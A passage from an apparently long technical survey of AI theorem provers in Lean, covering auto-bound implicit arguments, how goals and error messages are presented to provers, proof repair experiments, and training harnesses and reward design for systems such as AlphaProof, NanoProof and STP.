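The theorem now states that *n* ≤ *k* for every natural number *k*, which is false when *n* is 1, *m* is 2 and *k* is 0. The intended theorem is easy to prove, but a prover could use its whole budget on this false one.

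Two settings control the feature. `autoImplicit` turns it on, and `relaxedAutoImplicit` extends it from single letters, optionally followed by digits, to any undeclared name. Both are on by default in the manual for Lean 4.23. Lean's *Headers and Signatures* gives an example in which somebody misspells the type `Answer` as `Asnwer`. The settings treat the two mistakes as follows:

| Settings | `k` | `Asnwer` |
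|---|---|---|
| Both on | New variable | New variable |
| Only `relaxedAutoImplicit` off | New variable | Error |
| `autoImplicit` off | Error | Error |

Mathlib's developers turn automatic binding off for their files, though Lean users pointed out in 2024 that anyone can turn it back on in a single file. The setting doesn't automatically apply to other projects that import Mathlib, so a line that causes an error in Mathlib can become a false theorem in a benchmark.

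An older page, Lean's *Auto Bound Implicit Arguments*, limits the feature to single lower-case or Greek letters. It says that Lean's developers love the feature but realise that some users may feel uncomfortable with it. In a 2023 discussion, one user complained of being unable to write five lines of Lean without getting confused and switching it off. In reply to another suggestion, Mario Carneiro said that such decisions "aren't made by a vote" but by convincing the developers.

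The editor now displays these variables in grey, which helps people notice them. Rute (2025), in *v4.18.0*, welcomed the feature, which he had wanted for years. A prover that exchanges only plain text with Lean doesn't benefit unless its harness passes this information on.

### Learning what to leave out

A short proof can depend on all these conventions at once. In an example from category theory, de Moura and colleagues define how to combine two natural transformations, which are structured ways of getting from one functor to another. To process these few lines, the elaborator has to insert coercions, choose a meaning for the composition symbol, find the right category, and work out the arguments of several theorems. They report that a single definition or proof can produce hundreds of constraints.

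A prover could try to avoid these conventions by writing every argument itself, since putting `@` before a function's name makes its implicit arguments explicit. Its proofs would be valid but much longer, and would look very different from the human proofs in its training data. But if it leaves out too much, the elaborator can't reconstruct the rest.

To write short proofs, a prover has to learn what Lean can work out from context. It may learn that `append` doesn't need the type of the items, but that `1 / 2` needs a type annotation to mean one half. Both rules come from design choices rather than from logic. Whoever wrote `append` made its type argument implicit, and Lean's developers made the natural numbers the default type for numerals.

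### How Lean prints a goal

Here is a goal as Lean normally prints it:

```
a b : Nat
⊢ a + b = b + a
```

With the hidden arguments shown, it looks like this:

```
a b : Nat
⊢ @Eq Nat
    (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) a b)
    (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) b a)
```

`HAdd.hAdd` is the general addition function behind the plus sign. The three `Nat`s after it are the types of the two inputs and the result, and `instAddNat` is the instance that supplies addition of natural numbers. The explicit statement is about nine times as long as the normal one and still leaves out some technical details about the levels of types. *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) also mentions `HAdd.hAdd` in its account of how Lean elaborates `Real.sin x + 1`.

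The short form is easier for people to read and saves space for a language model, but it can hide information the prover needs. By default, Lean prints `1 / 2 = 0` the same way whether the numbers are natural or rational, though the statement has a one-word proof for natural numbers and is false for rationals. Goals with variables are usually less ambiguous because the hypotheses list the variables' types.

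Kudryashov (2023), in *Pretty-printing and auto-params*, found a stranger case. He defined a statement `f` with two arguments, a number *x* and a function *g*. It claims that *g*(*x*) = *x*. If the user leaves out *g*, Lean uses the function that returns its input unchanged. He then set up a hypothesis with the default function and a goal with a function that adds 5:

```
hypothesis:   3 = 3        printed as   f 3
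goal:         3 + 5 = 3    printed as   f 3
```

The two printed forms match, so a prover that reads only this text could reasonably try to close the goal with the hypothesis, and Lean will reject the attempt. Another user pointed out that a person could see the hidden function by hovering over the expression in the editor. Lean may print this case differently now, but any printer that leaves out arguments can make different terms look the same.

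When a goal contains a proof inside a larger expression, Lean prints a placeholder instead of the proof. This omission does less harm than some others because the kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a prover rarely needs to know which one is there.

The printer also displays the names of hypotheses. If the user hasn't chosen a name, Lean makes one up and marks it with a dagger. For example, after a proof that *n* < 2*n* splits into the cases where *n* is zero and where it isn't, the second goal might look like this:

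```
case succ
n✝ : Nat
h : n✝ + 1 > 0
⊢ n✝ + 1 < 2 * (n✝ + 1)
```

A prover can see `n✝` but has to give the variable an ordinary name before referring to it in a tactic. According to Lean's documentation, the same rule for automatic parameters stops other code from depending on a name that the software picked arbitrarily. Like the advice against plain `simp` in the middle of a proof, the rule mainly helps people who maintain a library.

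### Does seeing the goals help?

Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025), in *LeanTree*, compared provers that could and couldn't see Lean's printed goals. They used Llemma-7B, a language model trained on mathematics, and the miniF2F test problems. When it wrote one tactic at a time, the model had ten attempts per problem, each with up to 25 tactics. These are the averages over five runs:

| Method | Problems solved |
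|---|---|
| Write the whole proof at once | 9.6% |
| Write one tactic at a time without seeing the goals | 5.3% |
| Write one tactic at a time and see the goals | 18.4% |

Showing the model the goals more than tripled the success rate of the step-by-step method. Without them, the model had to infer what each tactic had done, and it did better writing the whole proof than writing one tactic at a time.

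Kripner and colleagues call these results preliminary, and Llemma is weak by current standards. As Kripner and Straka describe it, Goedel-Prover-V2 doesn't read the goal after each step, yet it solves most of the benchmark. A strong enough model can apparently keep track of much of the proof on its own. The experiment compared the usual printed goals only with no goals at all, so it doesn't show whether printing them differently would have worked better.

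### Separating goals

LeanTree is mainly a tool for splitting a proof state into goals that a prover can work on independently. To prove that *n* × *m* = 0 exactly when *n* = 0 or *m* = 0, a prover could consider whether each number is zero, which gives four goals. Lean normally keeps these in one list, and most tactics work on the first goal, so the prover has to deal with the other three before it reaches the last.

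Kripner and colleagues argue that separate goals are better for AI provers. The prover can work on several at once, start with any of them, and reuse a proof if the same goal appears elsewhere. Each goal is also shorter than the full list, which tends to grow during a search and become less and less like the text in a language model's general training data.

Goals that share a hole are the exception, and they also make extra work for `aesop`. LeanTree detects these goals and, by default, keeps them together until a tactic fills the hole.

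Human proofs need a lot of preparation before a prover can learn from them in this form. People write several rewrites on one line, put proofs inside other proofs, and handle all the cases of an argument in one block. LeanTree breaks these into small steps. It also adds a step that names variables like `n✝`, using the `case` tactic because the alternative, `rename`, is rare in human proofs. The first version couldn't convert 23 percent of Mathlib's tactic proofs. Kripner and Straka report that a later version fails on 9.53 percent.

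The published experiment didn't compare separate goals with a full list, so it doesn't test whether separation helps. The argument for separation is still plausible. Lample and colleagues used separate goals in their earlier prover, and AlphaProof does too.

### Names, order and going in circles

NanoProof, the prover that Kripner and Straka built with LeanTree, reads each printed goal and suggests a tactic. It has a billion parameters and solved 50.8 percent of the miniF2F test problems at pass@16. Its developers tried to make it less sensitive to how a goal looks.

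During reinforcement learning, NanoProof trains on proofs it has already found. Before reusing a step, the software sometimes gives the hypotheses random names, sometimes shuffles them, and changes the tactic to match. For instance, it could turn the first of these examples into the second:

```
h₁ : x < y
h₂ : y < z
⊢ x < z
tactic: exact lt_trans h₁ h₂

p : y < z
q : x < y
⊢ x < z
tactic: exact lt_trans q p
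```

The mathematics is the same, so a model that has learned the argument should do equally well on both, while one that has only learned to type `h₁ h₂` will fail on the second. A possible drawback of the method is that random names remove the hints that human names often carry, such as `ih`, which Lean users commonly use for an induction hypothesis.

Kripner and Straka didn't test NanoProof without the renaming and shuffling, so there is no measurement of how much names and order affect the model. Including both steps suggests that they expected some effect.

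They also keep the prover from looping. Rewriting *a* + *b* = *c* with the rule that addition is commutative gives *b* + *a* = *c*, and a second rewrite restores the original goal. Lean accepts both steps. NanoProof rejects a tactic if the resulting goal matches an earlier one on the same path, ignoring differences in names, order and spacing. This can't make a theorem unprovable, because any proof of the repeated goal would also work for the earlier one.

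In one run, the check rejected 18 percent of otherwise valid tactics because they led to goals that had already appeared. A check that required exact matches would have caught fewer, but Kripner and Straka don't report how many of the repeated goals were exact copies and how many differed in names or order.

Such a check also depends on the printer. If it compares printed text, as its handling of spacing suggests, it could count two different goals that print identically as a repetition. Kudryashov's example shows how this could happen, though it's probably rare in ordinary proofs.

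A more direct test would train copies of the same prover on goals printed in different ways. One copy could be trained on Lean's usual output, another on output that shows all the hidden arguments, and a third on the usual output with random names. Neither LeanTree nor NanoProof includes this comparison. Showing every hidden argument would probably not be the best choice for a small model. NanoProof's initial training used sequences of 768 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads, and a long goal printed in full could easily exceed that. Showing only the types of numerals would take much less space and would be enough to distinguish the provable version of `1 / 2 = 0` from the false one.

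## English error messages as feedback

Lean gives the prover a new goal when a step works and a diagnostic, much of it in English, when a step fails. The diagnostic gives the line and column of the problem, a short description of what went wrong and, often, the goal state at that point. A few diagnostics also suggest a fix. For instance, if a theorem has been renamed, Lean may warn that the old name is deprecated and give the new one.

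Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, include an example in which a prover tried to show that 12 divides 4^(*n* + 1) + 20 for every natural number *n*. One of its steps claimed that 4^(*n* + 1) always leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12:

```
have h5 : 4 ^ (n + 1) % 12 = 4 := by
  induction (n + 1) with
  | zero => simp
```

Lean returned this message for the last line:

```
unsolved goals
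case zero
n : ℕ
h4 : n + 1 ≥ 1
⊢ False
```

The claim is true, but induction on *n* + 1 starts at 0, and 4^0 is 1, which leaves a remainder of 1. `simp` so reduced the goal to `False`, which is unprovable here. The useful information is in the formal part of the message, since "unsolved goals" could describe thousands of other failures. The prover then switched to induction on *n*, starting from 4 + 20 = 24, and this proof worked.

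### Fact and advice in three common messages

Lean's messages mix logical facts with facts about the software, and the wording assumes a reader who knows what to do next. These are three of the most common:

```
unknown identifier 'add_right_neg'

tactic 'rewrite' failed, did not find instance of
the pattern in the target expression

linarith failed to find a contradiction
```

The message about `add_right_neg` means that Lean can't find anything with that name. It has no bearing on whether the mathematics is right. The theorem, *a* + (−*a*) = 0, is still in Mathlib but is now called `add_neg_cancel`. A person who sees the message knows to check the spelling or search the library.

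The error message for a failed rewrite describes how the goal is written. If a hypothesis states that *a* + *b* = *c* and the goal contains *b* + *a*, rewriting with that hypothesis fails even though the two sums are equal. The message suggests comparing the equation with the goal and rearranging one of them.

The `linarith` message comes closest to a mathematical fact. For linear inequalities over the real numbers, if `linarith` completes its search without finding a contradiction, the goal doesn't follow from the inequalities it considered. The prover may have left out a fact, or the goal may be false. But the word "contradiction" makes sense only to a reader who knows that `linarith` starts by assuming the opposite of the goal. Lean's developers could have made the tactic print numbers that satisfy the hypotheses but not the goal, which would often be more informative.

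Li and colleagues replaced the names and goals in such messages with placeholders and counted the resulting templates. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, failed `linarith` calls, unknown identifiers and unsolved goals made up 52 percent of the errors on miniF2F. In the failures they collected for training this prover, 20 templates covered about 96 percent of the errors. Most of the English a prover gets from Lean is therefore a few stock phrases with different names filled in.

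### Repairing a proof or starting again

The simplest way to use an error message is to put it in the model's next prompt along with the failed proof. Baldur (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023) wrote whole proofs and repaired the ones that failed. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) cites Baldur as evidence that error messages are crucial for repair, but also cites research on ordinary programming in which repair did little better than a fresh attempt. Because a repair prompt changes several things at once, Li and Li tested its parts separately.

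The experiment used two models without further training: Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose language model run with its reasoning mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in Lean. The problems were ones from miniF2F that Qwen had solved on fewer than a quarter of its attempts in an earlier screening. For each problem, one failed proof by the model under test and its error message were held constant, and the model then generated four new proofs from each version of the prompt. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the four was valid.

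The instruction in the table is "Produce a correct, complete proof." The notice tells the model that it has already tried to prove the theorem and failed. Every row below the notice includes both sentences.

| What the prompt added to the theorem | Qwen, out of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 29 |
| Instruction | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice | 33 | 35 |
| Correct error | 41 | 30 |
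| Wrong error of similar type and length | 47 | 32 |
| Failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and correct error | 40 | 12 |
| Failed proof and wrong error of similar type and length | 27 | 12 |
| Failed proof and randomly chosen wrong error | 26 | 16 |
| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Both models did worse when shown their own failed proofs. Qwen's score fell from 33 to 18, and adding the correct error message raised it to 40. An incorrect message helped much less, so Qwen was responding to the content of the message, not just to getting feedback. But Qwen solved 45 problems when it got only the instruction and started again. The gap between 40 and 45 is small enough to be chance, so the experiment gives no reason to think that repair was better than a fresh attempt.

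When the prompt left out the failed proof, the correct error message had no clear advantage over a wrong one for either model. This makes sense if the message mainly helps a model avoid repeating a mistake shown in the prompt. When the prompt included the failed proof, Qwen copied it exactly in 16.6 percent of samples and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8 percent, and none of the copies worked. Another theorem's failed proof did little or no harm, which suggests that the problem wasn't just having a bad proof in the prompt. Li and Li don't claim that copying caused the lower scores, since they didn't test this directly.

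The five-word instruction tripled the number of problems Qwen solved, from 15 to 45, though it contains no information about Lean or the theorem. It also raised the median length of Qwen's answers from about 800 characters to about 3,000. Error messages also helped Qwen more when the instruction was present. Adding the correct error to the failed proof then raised its score by 22 problems, compared with five without the instruction.

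### Obsolete Lean 3 syntax

Much of Qwen's improvement had little to do with mathematics. Fifty of its fixed failed proofs used the syntax of Lean 3, which Lean 4 doesn't accept. Here is a shortened example from Li and Li, with the repaired version below it:

```
-- Lean 3
begin
  have h₂ : x = 3 * y := by linarith,
  rw [h₂] at h₁,
  ...
end

-- Lean 4
by
  have h₂ : x = 3 * y := by linarith
  rw [h₂] at h₁
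  ...
```

The argument is the same in both versions. The repair replaced `begin` and `end` with `by` and removed the commas.

Splitting Qwen's results by the syntax of the failed proof gives these numbers:

| What the prompt added to the theorem | 50 problems with Lean 3 proofs | Other 117 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 31 | 14 |
| Instruction and notice | 21 | 12 |
| Failed proof | 8 | 10 |
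| Failed proof and wrong error of similar type and length | 15 | 12 |
| Failed proof and correct error | 25 | 15 |

Seventeen of the 22 extra problems that Qwen solved when given the correct error message were in the Lean 3 group. The other five are too few to rule out chance. Showing Qwen a Lean 3 proof also led it to write more Lean 3. The word `begin` appeared in 73.5 percent of its new attempts, compared with 32.5 percent when the prompt had only the instruction and the notice.

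In 48 of the 50 cases, the message flagged `begin` as an unknown identifier. Lean 4 doesn't use `begin` as a keyword, so it treats the word as an undefined name. The message doesn't mention Lean 3, but Qwen had learned both versions of the language from human text, so the message was enough to indicate which one the checker required. A prover trained only on Lean 4 would have had no Lean 3 syntax to correct.

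Outdated knowledge may also explain why DeepSeek-Prover benefited so little. Its failed proofs were in Lean 4, but 18 of their errors were for unknown names, such as `add_right_neg`, and all 18 names had been valid in the version of Mathlib that its developers used in 2024. The error message identifies the old name but doesn't give the new one, in this case `add_neg_cancel`, so it is of little use to a model that has never seen the new name. When the prompt contained both the failed proof and the correct error message, 94 percent of DeepSeek-Prover's samples on these problems still used the missing name.

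Thirty of the problems were impossible for either model because their statements used an old notation for sums or products that current Mathlib doesn't support. Leaving them out doesn't change the conclusions.

### Up to 64 attempts

A prover can make many attempts and get a new message each time. Li and Li tested this on 11 problems per model, with ten runs per problem and up to 64 attempts in each run. The prompt kept a history of recent failures, dropping the oldest when it became too long. For comparison, they estimated how often 64 independent attempts would succeed with no history.

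| What the history contained | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and correct errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and wrong errors of similar type and length | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Correct errors only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| No history | 62.8% | 75.3% |

Qwen again did about twice as well with correct error messages as with failed proofs alone. This time obsolete syntax can't explain much of the gain, because Lean 3 errors made up less than 1 percent of the failed attempts in the histories that included proofs. A model can therefore learn more from error messages than which version of Lean it is using. Even with the messages, repair was no better than starting again, and Qwen read about 9,100 tokens per attempt with the full history, compared with 115 without it.

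These percentages are rough because each model had only 11 problems. For Qwen, starting again with no history could plausibly be anywhere from 42 percentage points better than full repair to 5 points worse. The one-step experiment used more problems but only one failed proof for each, and the failed proofs it used for Qwen contained more syntax errors than the model's current failures do. Neither experiment used models with further training for this kind of repair, and a reasoning model might use the same messages better.

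### When repair is worth it

Li and colleagues explain when repair should win. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a repair succeeds with probability *r*. Their simplest search picks a starting point at random each time, either the bare theorem or one of the earlier failures. In *n* attempts, it starts from the theorem about *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n* times and repairs a failed proof the rest of the time. If *p* and *r* stay the same throughout, the approximate chances of success are:

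```
fresh attempts only:   1 − (1 − p)^n
with repair:           1 − (1 − p)^H × (1 − r)^(n − H)
```

Repair does better than fresh attempts exactly when its success rate, *r*, is greater than theirs, *p*. For 64 attempts, *H* is about 4.7, so nearly all the attempts are repairs. If a fresh attempt works 1 percent of the time, 64 fresh attempts have a 47 percent chance of at least one success. Using repair raises this to 71 percent if *r* is 2 percent but lowers it to 29 percent if *r* is 0.5 percent.

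Li and Li's results fit this picture if showing a model its own mistake usually left *r* no higher than *p*. Training can raise *r*. In *Compile to Compress*, Li and colleagues collected failed and successful proofs of the same problem by the same prover, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain how to get from the failed proof to the successful one. They trained the prover on these examples, then on successful repairs from its own searches. The prover saw only the latest failed proof, with each error message inserted at the line it concerned.

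The test used 660 Putnam competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem. Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model, solved 41 problems with fresh attempts. A copy trained further on complete proofs, without repair examples, solved 44. The copy trained to repair solved 104 with random search, using almost the same total number of input and output tokens as the original. Adding a second model that had learned to judge which attempts were worth continuing raised the score to 110.

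Repair was most useful where fresh attempts rarely worked. On the miniF2F problems that the original model needed 5 to 64 attempts to solve, the repair-trained model solved 77 percent with fresh attempts and 62 percent by repeatedly repairing one proof. On the problems that the original model hadn't solved in 64 attempts, fresh attempts solved 11 percent, repeated repair solved 13 percent, and a guided mixture of the two solved 26 percent. This last group has only about 38 problems, so a single problem changes the score by nearly 3 percentage points.

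Even after training, the model rarely fixed any particular error on these hard problems. It fixed 4.04 percent of "failed to synthesize" errors, which usually mean that the elaborator couldn't find an instance it needed, and 1.38 percent of unknown identifiers. It fixed 0.07 percent of failed `linarith` calls, though these were the most common error in its training data. A missing name or type may need only a small correction, while a failed `linarith` call may need a new idea that the error message doesn't supply.

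### Learning from damaged proofs

Public libraries contain finished proofs but hardly any failed drafts, so researchers who want to train a model to repair proofs have to get the failures somewhere else. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, made them by damaging proofs that worked. They started with 39,492 theorems and produced about 260,000 broken proofs in four ways:

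- A program replaced a theorem name with the name of a related theorem.
- A program replaced tactics with similar ones, such as `nlinarith` with `linarith`.
- A language model filled in a deleted line incorrectly.
- A language model rewrote the end of the proof incorrectly.

Each example in the dataset, called APRIL, contains the broken proof, Lean's error message, the goal state, the working proof, and an English explanation and suggested fix written by DeepSeek-V3. With one try at each test proof, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters repaired 1.1 percent before training and 27.4 percent afterwards. The much larger Goedel-Prover-V2 repaired 26.8 percent without this training, though it is normally run with more than one try.

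The improvement varied widely by type of damage. The 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover improved from 12.7 to 36.8 percent on replaced theorems and from 19.6 to 41.7 percent on replaced tactics, but fell from 20.0 to 18.5 percent on single lines that a language model had written incorrectly. The training seems to have taught this prover mostly to undo the substitutions made by the researchers' program. Mistakes that a model makes on its own are probably more like the incorrect lines, where the training didn't help.

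### Adding what the message leaves out

Rocq's command-line errors often contain less information than Lean's. If a rewrite fails, Rocq may report only that it found no matching subterm, without showing the goal or hypotheses. In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that makes a temporary copy of the proof, inserts a command just before the failing step to print the goal state, and runs Rocq again. It then gives the language model both the original error and the printed goals.

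Rocq stops at the first error, so finding the errors in three faulty branches of a proof normally takes three rounds. RAIN temporarily marks the faulty branch as admitted, which lets Rocq continue to the next one, and collects up to two further errors. If several branches fail in a similar way, the model may infer that it split the proof badly at the start.

Zhou and colleagues tested these additions on 100 theorems from real Rocq projects, with ten attempts at each:

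| Feedback | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Goal state and several errors | 90.9% |
| Goal state and first error only | 91.4% |
| Several errors without the goal state | 88.0% |
| Ordinary Rocq errors | 86.8% |

The goal state helped a little, but collecting several errors made no clear difference to the success rate. The two additions mainly saved money and time. On theorems that both versions could prove, the full system cost 25.6 percent less and took 30.9 percent less time than the one with ordinary errors.

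The model in this test, DeepSeek-v4-flash, could search the project for useful theorems and run Rocq any number of times within 30 minutes. Such an agent can look for information that a poor error message leaves out. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general coding agent Codex succeeded on 94.7 percent of attempts, slightly more than RAIN's 92.7 percent, though it cost more. Better diagnostics may therefore affect how quickly a strong agent finds a proof more than whether it finds one.

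### Could a numeric code replace the English?

A developer could replace "unknown identifier" with a number such as 17 and keep the rest of the message. None of these four studies tried this, but some of their results help predict what would happen.

A code that gave only the type of error, without the particular name, location or goal, would probably lose most of the benefit. In Li and Li's one-step experiment, a wrong error message of the right type and length raised Qwen's score from 18 to 27, about the same as the 26 it reached with a randomly chosen message. The correct message raised it to 40. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong message can also mislead the model with details from another problem.

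The location of the messages seems to matter too. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a Kimina prover to repair proofs, one with the messages inserted at the relevant lines and the other with them all at the end. Both copies made one fresh attempt and one repair on each of 477 problems. The copy with inserted messages solved 284, and the other solved 272 at best. Two fresh attempts by the original model solved 277, so a repair with the messages at the end was slightly less effective than a second attempt without them.

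A code that kept these details might work nearly as well as English for a prover that trains on its own failures. The prover would need to learn only about 20 codes to cover most errors, and it could infer their meanings from successful repairs. A general-purpose model without this training would probably have more trouble with the codes, because its training data includes many explanations of "unknown identifier" and none of "error 17". The prompt could list what the codes mean, but that would reintroduce the English.

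The clearest test would be to train two copies of a prover on the same failures, with the same names, locations and goals, but describe the errors to one copy in English and to the other in codes. Li and Li suggest a related experiment that would change only the name or the location in a message. Codes would remove the English words but keep the developers' classification of mistakes. For example, Lean distinguishes an unknown identifier from an unknown constant, and a prover trained with codes would still learn that distinction.

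## Training harnesses: limits, rewards and what counts as a proof

A prover receives an error message only if its harness passes it on. The harness also determines which of the prover's attempts earn a reward, and therefore what the prover learns from them.

### One training step

Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, describe a harness from EPFL, a university in Lausanne. It serves a prover that writes whole proofs, and one training step goes roughly like this:

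1. The harness draws 128 theorem statements, and the prover writes eight proofs of each, which makes 1,024.
2. Each proof goes into a file with a standard header that loads Mathlib. The file may not import anything else.
3. The harness rejects files that are too long, that contain no theorem, or that use a forbidden word such as `sorry`, which leaves a gap in a proof, or `axiom`, which adds an assumption.
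4. It sends the remaining files to 64 Lean processes, which already have Mathlib in memory. Lean has 60 seconds for each proof.
5. If Lean accepts a file, the harness checks that the theorem in it is the one it asked for.
6. Valid proofs earn a reward, and training makes the prover more likely to write similar ones.

A harness for a prover that works tactic by tactic also returns the new goal state after each step.

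Some of these rules can reject correct mathematics. The check in step 5 compares the two theorems as Lean prints them, so a proof can fail because the prover wrote "for all *y*" where the original had "for all *x*". The result can also depend on the version of Lean. Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 proofs in two versions and got different results for 259. In 247 of these, the newer version rejected a proof that the older one had accepted.

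When collecting test data, the EPFL harness allowed each proof 180 seconds and 800,000 heartbeats. A heartbeat is Lean's own unit of work, based on how much memory it allocates, so a heartbeat limit, unlike a limit in seconds, doesn't depend on the speed of the computer. Memory also restricts how many proofs a harness can check at once. The machines that collected the data had 1,008 GiB, or about 16 GiB for each of the 64 processes.

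### LeanDojo, Pantograph and Kimina Lean Server

Many researchers build on existing tools for communicating with Lean. LeanDojo runs tactics for a prover and extracts training data from human proofs, including the premises each tactic used. According to Kripner and Straka, LeanDojo applies each tactic to the whole list of goals, so a prover can't search the goals separately.

Pantograph lets a prover work on goals separately and reports which goals share a hole. Kripner and Straka find it less convenient for building up a file in which later theorems depend on earlier definitions.

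Kimina Lean Server checks many complete files in parallel and keeps imported libraries loaded between files. When Milikic and colleagues tested it on 10,000 proofs, it averaged 0.164 seconds per proof, compared with 0.179 for their own harness, which also checked theorem statements and looked for forbidden words.

### What AlphaProof and NanoProof reward

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof's harness. The observation is the goal state as Lean prints it, and the action is a tactic, written as text. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so proofs with fewer steps score higher.

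When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. Here are two possible proofs of the same theorem:

```
Proof A: one split, then branches of 4 and 4 tactics
   longest path:  1 + 4 = 5        all tactics:  1 + 4 + 4 = 9

Proof B: one split, then branches of 1 and 6 tactics
   longest path:  1 + 6 = 7        all tactics:  1 + 1 + 6 = 8
```

AlphaProof's harness scores a proof by its longest branch, so A gets −5 and B gets −7, although B has fewer tactics. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that adding up all the tactics would be more natural, but they chose the longest branch because it encourages the prover to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. NanoProof uses the same idea, with a reward of −*d* for a proof tree of depth *d*. The kernel would accept both A and B, so this preference comes entirely from the developers.

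The reward also doesn't depend on how long each tactic is. The supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper includes AlphaProof's proof of a Putnam problem about infinite sums. Some single tactics in it contain several smaller proofs, a variable is named `and`, and there are pointless brackets, as in `(by ((bound)))`. Few people would write a proof this way. But if every tactic subtracts one point, fitting more into each one raises the reward, and untidiness doesn't lower it. The style may have other causes too. NanoProof's harness limits a tactic to 24 tokens, which leaves less room for such habits.

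NanoProof trains on its own proofs only after software has removed the unnecessary steps, so it imitates neater proofs than the ones it found.

In both systems, about 10 percent of the training examples during reinforcement learning are still steps from Mathlib's human-written proofs. AlphaProof's developers also extended the environment with about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics for routine work, such as simplifying the numerator of 3/4 to 3. Mathlib has since adopted many of these additions.

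### Choosing problems at the edge of ability

A prover learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. AlphaProof's training set had about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. Because some translations were wrong, the harness made the prover try to disprove statements half the time, so that it could also learn from false ones.

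A program called the matchmaker chose the statements. The supplement gives the weights it used:

| Status of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Interesting | 1 |
| Undecided | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

An "interesting" statement was therefore 1,000 times as likely to come up as a fully proved one. Kripner and Straka describe a similar matchmaker in NanoProof. After a set number of attempts, it lowers the weight of any theorem that the prover has never proved or has proved many times in a row. In AlphaProof, these two numbers were 8 attempts and 12 proofs.

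AlphaProof's harness also allowed more search after each failed attempt at a statement. The budget began at 250 simulated steps and grew by 17 percent with each failure. It would reach its limit of 16,000 after about 27 failures.

Kripner and Straka added a rule that makes the matchmaker lower a theorem's weight once NanoProof has found a one-tactic proof of it, because no shorter proof exists. This makes sense only if the aim is to find short proofs as well as valid ones. The rule also makes problems that a single call to `linarith` can solve gradually rarer in training, so the prover spends more time on problems that need several steps.

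### Rewards for single tactics

A prover that writes whole proofs usually gets a single reward for each one. If the first nine tactics work and the tenth fails, it gets no more than if none had worked. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, also use Lean to score each tactic.

If the whole proof is valid, every tactic scores 1. Otherwise, the tactics before the first error get one fixed score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get another that marks them as errors. For example, if the third of five tactics fails, the first two count as sound and the last three as errors. Lean might not report an error in the fourth tactic, but Kim and Yun don't give it credit because the prover wrote it after a mistake.

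The training method then subtracts the share of attempts at the problem that succeeded, so it penalizes a mistake more on problems the prover usually solves. Each tactic's score applies only to the tactic's first token, while the reward for the whole proof applies to every token.

Kim and Yun applied this training to STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters. With 32 attempts per problem, its score rose from 55.9 to 57.1 percent on miniF2F and from 17.2 to 18.6 percent on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. With 64 attempts, it rose from 56.7 to 59.2 percent on miniF2F but fell from 19.1 to 19.0 percent on ProofNet. Some of the improvement could come from the extra training rather than the new rewards, but Kim and Yun report that scoring tactics also did better than scoring only whole proofs in most of their comparisons.

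A tactic that causes no error may not be useful. Lean accepts a tactic that changes the goal from an "or" statement to its false half, and this dead end gets the same score as a helpful step in another failed proof. The method scores whether Lean accepts a tactic, which is easier to check than whether the prover is making progress.

### Teaching a model to invent good problems

On hard problems, a model may almost never earn a reward, even a well-designed one. In one experiment in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements succeeded. STP addresses this by having the model invent easier problems for itself. The model acts as both a conjecturer that proposes new statements and a prover that tries to prove them. STP starts from a model that has already learned from human proofs, unlike systems that begin with only axioms.

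The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof. Dong and Ma then choose which of its new statements to use as training examples:

- The prover must succeed on at least one attempt but no more than a quarter of them.
- The new proof must use the same lemma.
- Of the statements that remain, an "elegancy filter" removes the 20 percent with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement.

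The last rule counts a statement as elegant if it is short relative to its proof. Many mathematicians also admire theorems that are simple to state and hard to prove. The filter is meant to stop the conjecturer from making problems hard just by making them complicated. With this method, STP proved 28.5 percent of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large training set, compared with a previous best of 13.2 percent.

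In longer training runs, the conjecturer can still get worse. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, added a third role, the Guide, which is a language model that judges each new problem. Their system, SGS, works on a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems. For each unsolved one, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related problem, and the solver tries it eight times. The conjecturer's reward is:

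```
reward = (1 − share of attempts that succeed) × Guide's score
```

The first factor is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30 percent. A problem that the solver solves in two of eight attempts could have a first factor of 0.75. If the Guide gives the problem a score of 0.8, the reward is 0.6, before a final adjustment that puts the rewards in each batch on the same scale.

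The Guide gives high scores to problems that are related to the target and have a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions. Bailey and colleagues arrived at these criteria by reading the problems from a long test run and looking for flaws. They then told the Guide to mark down problems with those flaws, which taught the system their own idea of a clean and natural problem.

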